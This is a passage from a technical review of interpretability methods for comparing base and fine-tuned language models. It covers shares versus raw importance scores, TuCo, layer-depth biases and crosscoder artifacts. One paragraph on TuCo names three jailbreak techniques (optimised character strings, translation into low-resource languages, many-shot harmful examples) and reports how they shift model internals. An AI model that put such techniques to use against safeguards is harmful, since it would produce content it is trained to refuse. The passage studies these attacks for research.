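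The formula in the Mamba study divides by 1 when the gap is exactly zero, so an average over prompts may mix fractions with raw logits. It doesn't adjust gaps close to zero, which still inflate the scores. Averaging the effects and the gaps separately and then dividing once is safer. If two prompts have effects of 1 and 0.5 and gaps of 10 and 0.5, averaging the two fractions gives 0.55, mostly because of the second prompt. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.14.

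### Raw scores and a shared denominator

The simplest alternative to shares is to report the raw scores with their totals. In the four-component example, a reader would see that only the fourth score changed. A reader could also see if every score had doubled, but not whether a stronger mechanism or greater confidence was the cause.

If a study needs a scale from 0 to 1, it can divide both models' scores by the same number. Dividing by the original total of 10 gives scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the original model and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 for the changed model. The changed model's scores add up to 1.5, which correctly reflects its larger total.

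In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) took this approach to compare models that convert building regulations into Python code. They fine-tuned a 3B Llama model in three ways: by updating all its weights, with LoRA, and with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a 4-bit version of the model. They scored each word of a regulation by how much removing it lowered the log-probability of the target code. These scores are for words rather than components, but the arithmetic is the same.

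For each regulation, Shi and colleagues used a single colour scale for all three models, with the largest absolute score in any of them as its top. On a rule about drainage pipes, all three models relied on similar phrases, but the scores were higher with full fine-tuning and LoRA than with QLoRA. If each model had been given its own scale, its top word would always have had the darkest colour, and this difference would have been hard to see.

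They also compared the models' scores using cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. The average similarity was 0.45 between LoRA and QLoRA, and 0.29 between each of them and full fine-tuning. In the four-component example, the cosine similarity between the original and changed scores is 0.79, and doubling every score gives 1. Cosine similarity is useful for comparing patterns, but it doesn't show which component changed or whether the total grew.

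### Ratios between components

Statisticians have long studied the problems of shares in a field called compositional data analysis. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) explains that in the 1980s John Aitchison proposed analysing ratios between parts because, unlike shares, these ratios stay the same when other parts are added or removed.

In the four-component example, the ratio of the first score to the second is 4 to 3 in both models, while the ratio of the fourth to the first rises sixfold, from 1/4 to 6/4. These ratios show that the fourth component changed relative to the other three, but not whether its score rose or theirs fell. Scores of 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 and 1 would give the same ratios and shares as 4, 3, 2 and 6, but would mean that fine-tuning left the fourth score unchanged and reduced the other three by five-sixths.

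Biologists face this ambiguity because many of their instruments measure only shares. *Analysis of compositions of microbiomes with bias correction* warns that a change in the amount of one microbe can alter the relative abundance of all the others. *A scaling normalization method for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* (Robinson and Oshlack, 2010) shows how large the error can be when measuring gene activity. A sequencing machine reads a limited number of RNA fragments from each sample, so very active genes leave fewer reads for the rest.

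In a comparison of liver and kidney tissue, a group of highly active liver genes took up many of the liver reads, which made other genes look less active in the liver. After the read counts were divided by the total number of reads, 77 per cent of the genes that differed significantly appeared more active in the kidney. Among 545 "housekeeping" genes, which should be about equally active in both tissues, about 70 per cent appeared significantly more active in the kidney and 8 per cent in the liver.

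Robinson and Oshlack corrected this by assuming that most genes do not differ. They calculated each gene's log-ratio between the samples, discarded extreme values and used a weighted average of the rest to rescale the samples. The housekeeping figures became more balanced, at 41 per cent for the kidney and 26 per cent for the liver, although many housekeeping genes still appeared to differ. In their simulations, the method worked well until about 30 per cent of genes differed in the same direction.

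A simple version of this correction works in the four-component example, where the shares change by factors of 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 4. Dividing each factor by the median, 2/3, gives the true changes of 1, 1, 1 and 6. Another option is to choose the reference components in advance. *ADAPT* states that dividing by the combined share of a set of unchanged parts recovers the true change in every part. *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames* argues that, with suitable references, researchers can detect changes in microbes without measuring the total.

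It is hard to know which components are unchanged. If compression halves three of the four scores and leaves the fourth alone, the median correction will make the fourth appear to double. Comparing weights isn't enough to identify the unchanged components, because head A's noising score in the toy model from the first section rose fivefold though its weights didn't change. Researchers who have the raw scores should therefore use them, and treat the median correction as a check for a general change in scale.

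Ratios also fail when a score is zero, and log ratios require positive scores. Many components score zero after a cut-off is applied, and some have negative scores because they work against the right answer.

The table shows how each method would report two changes: a rise in the fourth score alone, and a doubling of every score.

| Method | Unchanged components when the fourth rises | Fourth component when it rises | All components when every score doubles |
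|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −33% | +300% | 0% |
| Raw score | 0% | +500% | +100% |
| Score divided by the original model's total | 0% | +500% | +100% |
| Share corrected by the median | 0% | +500% | 0% |

Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that ratios are not always necessary. Some data cover every possible part of a meaningful whole, such as the hours a person spends on each activity in a day. Every day has 24 hours, so if work takes up a larger share, other activities really lose time.

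Importance scores have no such fixed total. They are more like the fish stomach contents that Greenacre and Erb also analyse, where the total varies and may itself be informative. Dividing by the total discards that information, which generally can't be recovered from the shares. Greenacre and Erb suggest adding the missing size as an extra part. In the four-component example, one could set a ceiling of 20 for both models and add a filler of 10 to the original and 5 to the changed model. The first component's share would then be 0.2 in both. This is equivalent to dividing both models' scores by 20.

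### Splitting one model's computation

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) splits the fine-tuned model's computation on a single prompt into a part that comes from the original model and a part that comes from fine-tuning. This avoids comparing separate shares from two models.

The method runs the changed model and records the residual stream that enters each layer. It then gives the same input to the corresponding layer of the original model. The original layer's output is the pre-training component for that layer, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning component. Let $P$ and $F$ be the sums of these two components over all layers, at the last token. The final residual-stream vector is exactly the starting vector plus $P$ and $F$. TuCo, short for "tuning contribution", compares their sizes:

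$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{\lVert P\rVert_1 + \lVert F\rVert_1}$$

The double bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute entries. Suppose each of the four components is a layer whose score is the amount it writes in a single direction. Given the same inputs, the original layers write 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the changed layers write 4, 3, 2 and 6. The fine-tuning component is 0 in the first three layers and 5 in the last, so TuCo is 5/15, or a third. A layer with unchanged weights has a fine-tuning component of zero, even if earlier layers change its input.

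TuCo can detect internal changes that don't affect the final vector. Nuti and colleagues describe an original model with two layers that each write a vector *h*, the second by copying its input. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer writes 2*h* and the second writes nothing, so both models end with 2*h*. The original second layer writes 2*h* when given the fine-tuned model's input, so *P* is *h* + 2*h* = 3*h*. The fine-tuning components are *h* and −2*h*, which sum to −*h*, and TuCo is 1/4. TuCo can also miss changes, because it is zero when the fine-tuning components cancel completely.

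Nuti and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning component matters by multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. Raising it by 25 per cent in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. Choosing the best factor for each task raised accuracy on a broad knowledge test by an average of 1 to 2.7 per cent, depending on the model.

They then measured TuCo on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo: adding strings of characters found by optimisation, translating requests into languages with little training data, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. In four of six models, TuCo was clearly lower when a harmful request succeeded than when it failed.

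Nuti and colleagues take this as evidence that jailbreaks work by reducing the fine-tuning component. But TuCo is a share, so it also falls when the pre-training component grows. If the fine-tuning norm is 1 and the pre-training norm is 3, TuCo is 0.25. If a jailbreak doubles the pre-training norm and leaves the fine-tuning norm unchanged, TuCo falls to 0.14. Comparing each norm with and without the jailbreak would show which one changed.

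TuCo also differs from an importance comparison because it measures how much of the computation on a prompt comes from fine-tuning, and a large fine-tuning component may have little effect on the answer. It requires both sets of weights and takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

### Questions that shares answer

Shares are the right measure of how importance is distributed within each model. In the four-component example, the top two components have 70 per cent of the total importance in the original model and 67 per cent in the changed one, so importance is about equally concentrated in both, although a different component ranks first in each. A researcher who can study only a few components in each model might use shares to choose them.

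Shares are also useful when raw scores have no common unit, for example when a study measures one model in logits and the other in probabilities. They can then show that one component matters more relative to another, but not that either became stronger or weaker.

Some quantities inside a model do have a fixed total. A head's attention to the tokens it can see always adds up to 1. If fine-tuning raises the share that a head gives to one name from 20 to 65 per cent, the combined share of the other tokens really does fall, from 80 to 35 per cent. These shares still don't show how much the head affects the answer, because that also depends on what the head copies from those tokens and how strongly later components respond.

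## Reading differences between early and late layers

When researchers plot the differences between two models by depth, the late layers often seem to have changed most. This has three common causes, and only the first involves a larger change in the late layers themselves. First, training may move the weights of late layers further. Second, changes made in early layers may accumulate in the activations of later ones, even if the later weights stay the same. Third, some scoring methods assign most of the importance to components that write directly to the output, which tend to be late.

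### Larger updates in late layers

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured the pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but one was a state-space model and another was a recurrent network, both of which process text in order and keep a running summary. Billa recorded each model's activations on 290 short inputs at seven depths, before and after training. The change at each depth was measured by Procrustes distance, which is 0 if the two sets of activations are identical apart from a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances, so a positive slope means change tends to grow towards the output.

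The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs with standard training methods. Of these 190 runs, 38 froze the lower half of the model and another 38 gave earlier layers smaller learning rates, which favoured late layers by design. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs with the same learning rate in every layer, so freezing and smaller learning rates did not create the pattern.

The slope can be positive even when the distance doesn't rise steadily. In one run on Pythia-160M, the slope was +0.42, but the distance rose from 0.13 near the input to a peak of 1.18 at 40 per cent of the depth, then fell to 0.57 at the output.

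A simple explanation for the pattern is that late layers are closer to the training signal and therefore receive larger updates. To test this, Billa retrained five models with a control that equalises relative update size, the norm of a layer's weight change divided by the norm of its weights. After every training step, the control rescales the update $\Delta W_\ell$ of each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta W_\ell \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

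Each layer keeps the direction of its update but moves by 0.1 per cent of its own norm. If the pattern came only from larger steps in late layers, it should disappear.

The table shows the slopes under this control. In sequential blocks, the attention heads write to the residual stream before the MLP layer reads it, while in parallel blocks both read the same input. The word-prediction objectives train a model to predict the next word or fill in missing ones. The contrastive objectives train it to give similar activations to two versions of the same sentence.

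| Model | Blocks | Two word-prediction objectives | Two contrastive objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | +0.238, +0.239 | +0.668, +0.666 |
| OPT-125M | sequential | +0.296, +0.385 | −0.233, +0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | +0.605, +0.595 | −0.006, +0.384 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | −0.000, +0.018 | −0.106, −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | +0.160, +0.162 | −0.146, −0.159 |

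Billa counts the pattern as surviving in 10 of 12 sequential cases and 2 of 8 parallel ones, treating Pythia's +0.018 as a collapse. Much of this difference comes from the contrastive objectives, which give early layers almost no gradient, so the control amplifies mostly noise. In Pythia-160M, one contrastive objective moved the activations by 1.08 to 1.20 at every depth, which is close to the maximum and leaves little room for a slope. Without the contrastive objectives, the pattern survived in 6 of 6 sequential cases and 2 of 4 parallel ones.

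The control also changed how far the models moved overall. Billa chose $\tau$ to give about as much total change as standard training, but for Pythia-160M trained on next-word prediction, the distance at 40 per cent of the depth was 0.09 with standard training and 0.96 with the control. Pythia's flat profile may therefore partly reflect much heavier training.

The difference in slope between block types was smaller in larger models, and it reversed direction. On next-word prediction, the sequential OPT-125M had a slope 0.296 higher than that of the parallel Pythia-160M. At about ten times the size, Pythia-1.4B had the higher slope, +0.265 compared with +0.099 for OPT-1.3B, a difference of 0.166. One model of each type at each size is too little evidence for a rule about block types.

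In most of the word-prediction cases, therefore, larger steps in late layers can't fully explain the pattern. Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how far this applies to chat models.

### What two finished models can show

The control acts at every training step, so using it requires retraining the model. Comparing two finished models reveals only the net change in each layer, and steps of equal size can add up to very different net changes. For example, 15,625 steps of 0.1 per cent move a layer by about 12.5 per cent of its norm if their directions are random, but by more than 15 times its norm if they all point the same way.

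A researcher with only the finished models can still measure the relative update size of each layer. *LENS* (2026) does this for transformers retrained after a change to their normalisation and attention. The weight change was about 0.54 times the original norm in the last attention layer of one vision model and about 1.0 times in the last MLP layer of another. Dividing by the original norm matters because a layer with larger weights can change more in absolute terms without changing more in proportion.

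*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the absolute norm of the weight change in each layer. In OLMo2-13B, this norm was smallest in the early layers, at about 0.05, and rose steadily after the midpoint. If the norms of the original weights rise in the same way, the relative size of the change could be roughly constant across layers.

The profile also depends on the training method. In *NormTune* (2026), LoRA and two similar methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did on reasoning tasks, especially in the earlier layers. A late-heavy profile in a model trained with LoRA may therefore come partly from LoRA.

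A large weight change doesn't always have a large effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained selected subsets of LoRA parameters in three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Randomly chosen subsets changed by about as much as the selected ones but had little effect on the models' predictions.

A rough substitute for Billa's control is to equalise the net changes after training. Let $r_\ell$ be the relative update size of layer $\ell$ and $r_{\min}$ the smallest value in any layer that changed. For the layers that changed, the researcher builds a third model with weights

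$$W_\ell = W_\ell^{\text{original}} + \frac{r_{\min}}{r_\ell}\left(W_\ell^{\text{changed}} - W_\ell^{\text{original}}\right)$$

and compares it with the original. If the late layers still differ most, unequal net updates can't be the whole explanation. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because the layers adapted to one another at their full changes. The researcher should check that the third model still shows some of the new behaviour.

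Researchers can also compare fine-tuning with random weight changes. They add noise to every layer of the original model, matching the relative size of the real change in that layer, and plot the resulting differences by depth. If the real differences follow the same shape, they are not evidence that fine-tuning targeted the late layers for the task.

### Changes carried forward from earlier layers

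Even if training changes every layer equally, the two models' activations can differ more in later layers. Suppose a model has twelve layers, and fine-tuning changes what each layer adds to the residual stream by a vector of length 1. If those vectors point in unrelated directions, the two models' residual streams differ by about 1.7 after layer 3 and about 3.5 after layer 12. If the vectors all point the same way, the differences are 3 and 12.

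Dividing by the length of the stream can hide this growth. If each layer originally wrote a vector of length 10 in an unrelated direction, the stream's length would grow from 17 to 35 between layers 3 and 12. The relative difference in the case with unrelated changes would then be 10 per cent at both depths.

Billa's runs with a frozen lower half show that activations can change in layers whose weights did not. In BERT-base trained to predict missing words, the distance was 0.058 at a tenth of the depth and 0.090 at 40 per cent, both within the frozen half. The change must have come from below these layers, presumably from the word embeddings, and grown as it passed through them. But in GPT-2 medium trained on next-word prediction, the distance shrank from 0.091 to 0.016 between the same depths.

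Accumulation may also explain a result in *Not How Many, But Which*. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, but the largest changes in predictions appeared in the later ones. The study used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer to get a prediction. This method may contribute to the pattern, since the residual stream in early layers is often not yet in a form that the unembedding can decode.

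*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that accumulation is not always the main cause. It correlated the activation shifts from instruction tuning between every pair of layers, then looked for the split that best separated early from late layers. Correlations were 0.53 to 0.65 between shifts on the same side of the split and −0.09 to 0.14 between shifts on opposite sides. If the late shifts were mostly early ones carried forward unchanged, the correlations across the split should be higher.

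The same study found that the trend across layers depends on the measure. At every model size, instruction tuning disturbed the pattern of similarities between emotions more in the late third of the layers than in the early third, but the average activation shift did not rise steadily with depth. In the 27B model, the greater disturbance in the late third came entirely from the last two layers. Without them, the late third's value was 0.0043, less than half of the early third's 0.0100.

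Researchers can separate a layer's own change from the change it inherits by running both versions of the layer on the same input. Let $f$ and $f'$ be what the original and changed layers write, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the inputs they receive in their own models. Then

$$f'(h') - f(h) = \underbrace{f'(h') - f(h')}_{\text{change in the layer}} + \underbrace{f(h') - f(h)}_{\text{change in its input}}$$

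The first part is the fine-tuning component that TuCo measures. Plotting the two parts separately shows how much of a difference in a late layer comes from earlier layers, but not how much either part affects the answer.

### Components that write straight to the output

Direct attribution can place a change in a late layer even if fine-tuning changed only an early one. In the toy model from the first section, heads A and B feed MLP layer M, which multiplies the larger of their outputs by 4. Suppose fine-tuning makes A's output 1.5 times as large and changes nothing else. The logit difference rises from 4 to 6, and the scores change as follows:

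| Component | Direct logit attribution | Denoising score | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 → 0 | 4 → 6 | 1 → 3 |
| Head B | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| MLP layer M | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 |

Direct logit attribution assigns the whole increase to M. Patching detects a change in A, but M's score also rises because M passes on A's stronger signal.

The total effect of a patch is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to measure the direct effect. The researcher subtracts the component's corrupted output and adds its clean output just before the final normalisation of the corrupted run. No later layer processes this change, so it produces only the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

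Using the same method for both models doesn't remove the bias. Suppose fine-tuning raises the total effect of one early component and one late component by 1 each, but direct attribution captures only 20 per cent of the early effect and all of the late one. The measured differences will be 0.2 and 1, so the late component will seem to have changed five times as much.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared direct attribution with patching in two 32-layer reward models, which score how good a response is and help train chat models. A reward model ends in a single vector instead of an unembedding, so the direct contribution of each attention or MLP layer is its output multiplied by that vector. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of responses in every test.

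Patching ranked the layers very differently from the contribution scores. On one pair from the helpfulness data, the largest contributors in the model Skywork were the last three MLP layers (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while the largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On a correctness pair, the middle attention layers had the largest patching effects. Across three pairs for each model, the average rank correlation between the two methods was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for the other model, ArmoRM.

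Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late MLP layer but not for an early one. But this can't be true of the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation comes after it. That layer may instead make a large but nearly equal contribution to both responses' rewards, so that patching it has almost no effect.

The early patching effects also need caution, because 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward difference between good and bad responses in the helpfulness data (6.4). A patch that only carried over information from the other response would not normally have such a large effect, so it probably disrupted the model. Nadaf also patched activations at every position but measured direct contributions only at the last one, which could favour early layers in patching. The results show that the two methods can disagree badly, but one pair per test is too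 few to rank the layers reliably.

### Gradient scores that favour early layers

Other methods can have the opposite bias. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had 20 components, with four heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. Ye scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye then replaced the component's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on lists longer than those used in training.

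The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing but 0.27 for sorting, where one training run gave −0.18. Across the ten sorting models, the gradient ranking placed 21 second-layer heads at least six places too high and 17 last-layer heads at least six places too low. It placed no last-layer heads that far too high. The average gradient size was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last, so the earlier heads had an advantage from their position alone.

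Redundancy may partly explain the disagreement. Removing overrated components one at a time from a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results. That overstates the interaction because it compares the group's effect with the average for one component instead of the sum for the group. Still, the individual removals clearly understate how much the group matters, so part of the disagreement comes from the removal test.

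Ye's score also differs from attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by a change in activation. But attribution patching can favour early layers too. In one of the two robot-control models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, its estimates for most kinds of altered instruction were reasonably accurate in the early layers but increasingly too small in the later ones.

| Method | Model | Comparison | Layers the method favoured |
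|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | Two reward models | Patching | Late |
| Weight-gradient size | Four-layer sorting models | Removing one component | Early |
| Attribution patching | A robot-control model | Exact patching | Early |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the method and the model. Curvature error in gradient estimates can add to this bias. A researcher can check for it by patching a few components exactly at several depths in both models. If the ratio of estimated to exact effect changes with depth, the profile is unreliable.

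Adding up connection scores by layer can also favour early or late layers. In a model with twelve layers, the first layer can send information to eleven later layers and the output, but the last can send it only to the output. Suppose every connection has a true effect of zero and noise gives each an average absolute score of 0.04. Adding up the scores of outgoing connections then gives the first layer 0.48 and the last 0.04. Adding up those of incoming connections would favour late layers instead.

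### Where a model changed and where it is important

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the most important for the task. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. In every model and dataset, the activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

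Li and colleagues then scored the connections in the fine-tuned models with edge attribution patching and added up the absolute scores of the top 400 by layer. A few layers accounted for most of the total, and they often weren't the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. To check the scores, the researchers replaced the signals along the top 400 connections with those from corrupted prompts. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random connections. This confirms that the connections matter as a group, but it doesn't confirm that the scores divide importance correctly between layers.

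Normalised entropy measures how evenly importance is spread across layers. It is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 0 if one layer has everything. The values for importance were between 0.40 and 0.74, lower than those for attention changes. At least part of this gap comes from a cut-off, because the importance measure included only 400 connections while the attention measure included every head. If a cut-off leaves equal scores in three of twelve layers, the entropy is 0.44, even if the scores in the other nine were only just below the cut-off.

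The study measured importance after fine-tuning, not how much importance changed. A layer can be essential in both models without changing. The finding is a good reason not to use activation changes to locate the layers a task depends on, but it doesn't show where fine-tuning raised or lowered importance.

Li and colleagues tested the important components more directly by freezing those that two tasks shared and fine-tuning the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they report, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 per cent better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the shared components may have reduced the damage to performance on the second task, but training fewer weights might have had the same effect. Freezing an equal number of random components would separate the two explanations.

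*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found a similar separation using weights. Weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but their correlation with accuracy gains across models was strongest at about 60 per cent of the depth. The middle layers are therefore good candidates for further tests, though a correlation can't show that their changes caused the gains. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* swaps blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned models, which can test for causation without retraining.

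### Rescaling scores within each layer

If a method favours some depths, a researcher may rescale the scores separately within each layer. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, do this to choose which weights to freeze during fine-tuning. They score each weight by its squared gradient, averaged over recent training steps. They then set the lowest score in each layer to 0 and the highest to 1:

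$$\hat I_j = \frac{S_j - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of weight $j$, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in its layer.

Suppose three components in an early layer score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while three in a late layer score 1, 2 and 3. Rescaling each layer to run from 0 to 1 gives both layers scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. This removes an error if the method had exaggerated the late layer tenfold, but it removes a real difference if the late layer really was ten times as important. The rescaled scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as exact patching.

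Rescaling each model separately causes further problems in a comparison. The table shows two possible changes in the late layer.

| Late layer | Raw scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Every score doubles | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Only the highest score doubles | 1, 2, 6 | 0, 0.2, 1 |

If every score doubles, the change disappears. If only the highest score doubles, that component seems unchanged while the middle one seems to lose more than half of its importance. Dividing by a total creates the same kind of artifact, but here a single extreme score in each layer sets the scale.

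Lin and colleagues have a good reason to rescale, because they want to spread protection across layers. In Llama-3-8B, their method averaged 7.98 out of 10 on five tasks, compared with 7.71 for ranking all the weights by their raw scores and 7.82 for taking the same percentage from every layer. Another of their tests gives 7.83 for what appears to be the same raw ranking, so the gain over it may be closer to 0.15 than 0.27. These results support rescaling as a way to choose which weights to freeze, but they don't show that the layers are equally important.

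Rescaling preserves the order of components within a layer, so rescaled scores can reveal a change in that order. A change in which components pass a common cut-off is weaker evidence that their importance has changed. Lin and colleagues found that the set of protected weights changed faster in the upper layers than in the lower ones during training, but they chose those weights by applying one cut-off to the rescaled scores of all layers. If only the highest raw score in a layer rises, the layer's other rescaled scores fall, and some weights can lose protection even though their raw scores and order have not changed.

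When comparing two models, it is safer to divide both models' scores in a layer by the same number, such as the original model's highest score in that layer. In the example, if every score in the late layer doubled, the normalised scores would go from 0.33, 0.67 and 1 to 0.67, 1.33 and 2. This preserves the difference between the models within the layer but still hides how important the layer was to begin with, so the study should also report each layer's raw total. A very small divisor can turn noise into a large relative change, so the study should measure the noise floor separately at each depth.

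## Comparing learned features by relative size

A single head or layer handles many concepts, so a change in its score doesn't show which of them fine-tuning affected. Researchers therefore also compare features, each of which stands for a single concept. They usually do this with a crosscoder, a tool that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives each feature a size in each model, and researchers use the ratio of the two sizes to decide whether the feature is shared or belongs to one model. This ratio has the same weaknesses as other relative scores. It can also mislead because crosscoder training can itself push one of the sizes to zero.

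### How a crosscoder labels a feature

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations at one layer. For each token, an encoder converts the pair of activations into a list of numbers $f_j$, one per feature and nearly all zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations of the original model (*o*) and the changed model (*c*) from the same list:

$$\tilde h^{o} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,o} + b^{o}, \qquad \tilde h^{c} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,c} + b^{c}$$

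The vectors $d_j^{\,o}$ and $d_j^{\,c}$ are the feature's decoder vectors in the two models, and the $b$ terms are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. The first crosscoders limited the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which adds $\mu f_j(\lVert d_j^{\,o}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\,c}\rVert)$ to the loss for every feature, where $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength.

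If a feature helps to rebuild only the changed model's activations, its decoder vector for the original model should be close to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\,c}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\,o}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\,c}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\,o}\rVert)}\right)$$

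Their original models are base models and their changed models are mostly chat models. They label a feature "chat-only" if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A feature with a length of 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model scores exactly 0.9, so it counts as chat-only even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

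Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide one length by the sum of both. This gives the symmetric relative difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same feature scores 0.83 with their formula, so a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter.

A general change in scale also affects both versions. If every activation in the chat model were 25 per cent longer, a feature that the two models use equally would score 0.6 on the first formula, at the edge of the shared range. Minder and colleagues found longer activations in the chat model, which moved the whole distribution towards "chat-only".

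### Two ways to lose a feature that is there

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only, the first of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1.00 to the chat model's activations and 0.25 to the base model's. If the loss is simplified to half the squared error plus 0.3 times the size of each contribution, it is lowest when each contribution shrinks by 0.3, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The chat contribution becomes 0.70 and the base contribution becomes zero. The relative decoder norm is then 1, whereas the true contributions would give 0.875, which is below the cut-off. The base model's activations still contain the 0.25, which becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

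The penalty can shrink the shorter vector to zero because it adds the two vectors' lengths, so its pressure on the shorter vector stays constant as that vector shrinks. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, this pressure would weaken as the shorter vector shrank.

In the second artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. ("Latent" is another word for a dictionary feature.) A single shared feature with activation $f$ and decoder lengths of 1 and 1 adds $2f$ to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together add $f + f$, which is the same, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favour the single shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

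In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text. This is a real difference, but the label "chat-only" is misleading because the base model seems to have the concept too.

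### Latent scaling

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder and test whether the feature is present in the base model's activations. They take the feature as the chat model writes it and find the multiple that best fits the base activations over many inputs $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{o} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\,c} - h^{o}(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{o}}{\beta_j^{c}}$$

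The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{c}$. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

To find the cause of a high ratio, they repeat the fit on two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting every other feature's contribution, so it detects shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder rebuilds, so it detects a concept that other features supply in the base model. The table shows the ideal results, using the earlier numbers for shrinkage.

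| Case | Relative decoder norm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent from the base model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a feature truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the last two rows do not qualify.

A ratio between 0 and 1 is ambiguous. When a feature is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the strength of the concept multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. A $\nu$ of 0.3 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at 30 per cent of the strength, or that it has it at full strength in 30 per cent of cases.

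### What failed in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only, 2,132 (67 per cent) had a ratio above 0.6, so they were largely present in the base model too.

They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget. It ranks the active features across a whole batch of inputs and keeps only the strongest, in this case an average of 100 per input. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak decoder to zero. Splitting a shared concept also becomes wasteful, because it uses two places in the budget instead of one. This crosscoder labelled 134 features chat-only, and only one failed the test. The pattern was similar in other pairs of models:

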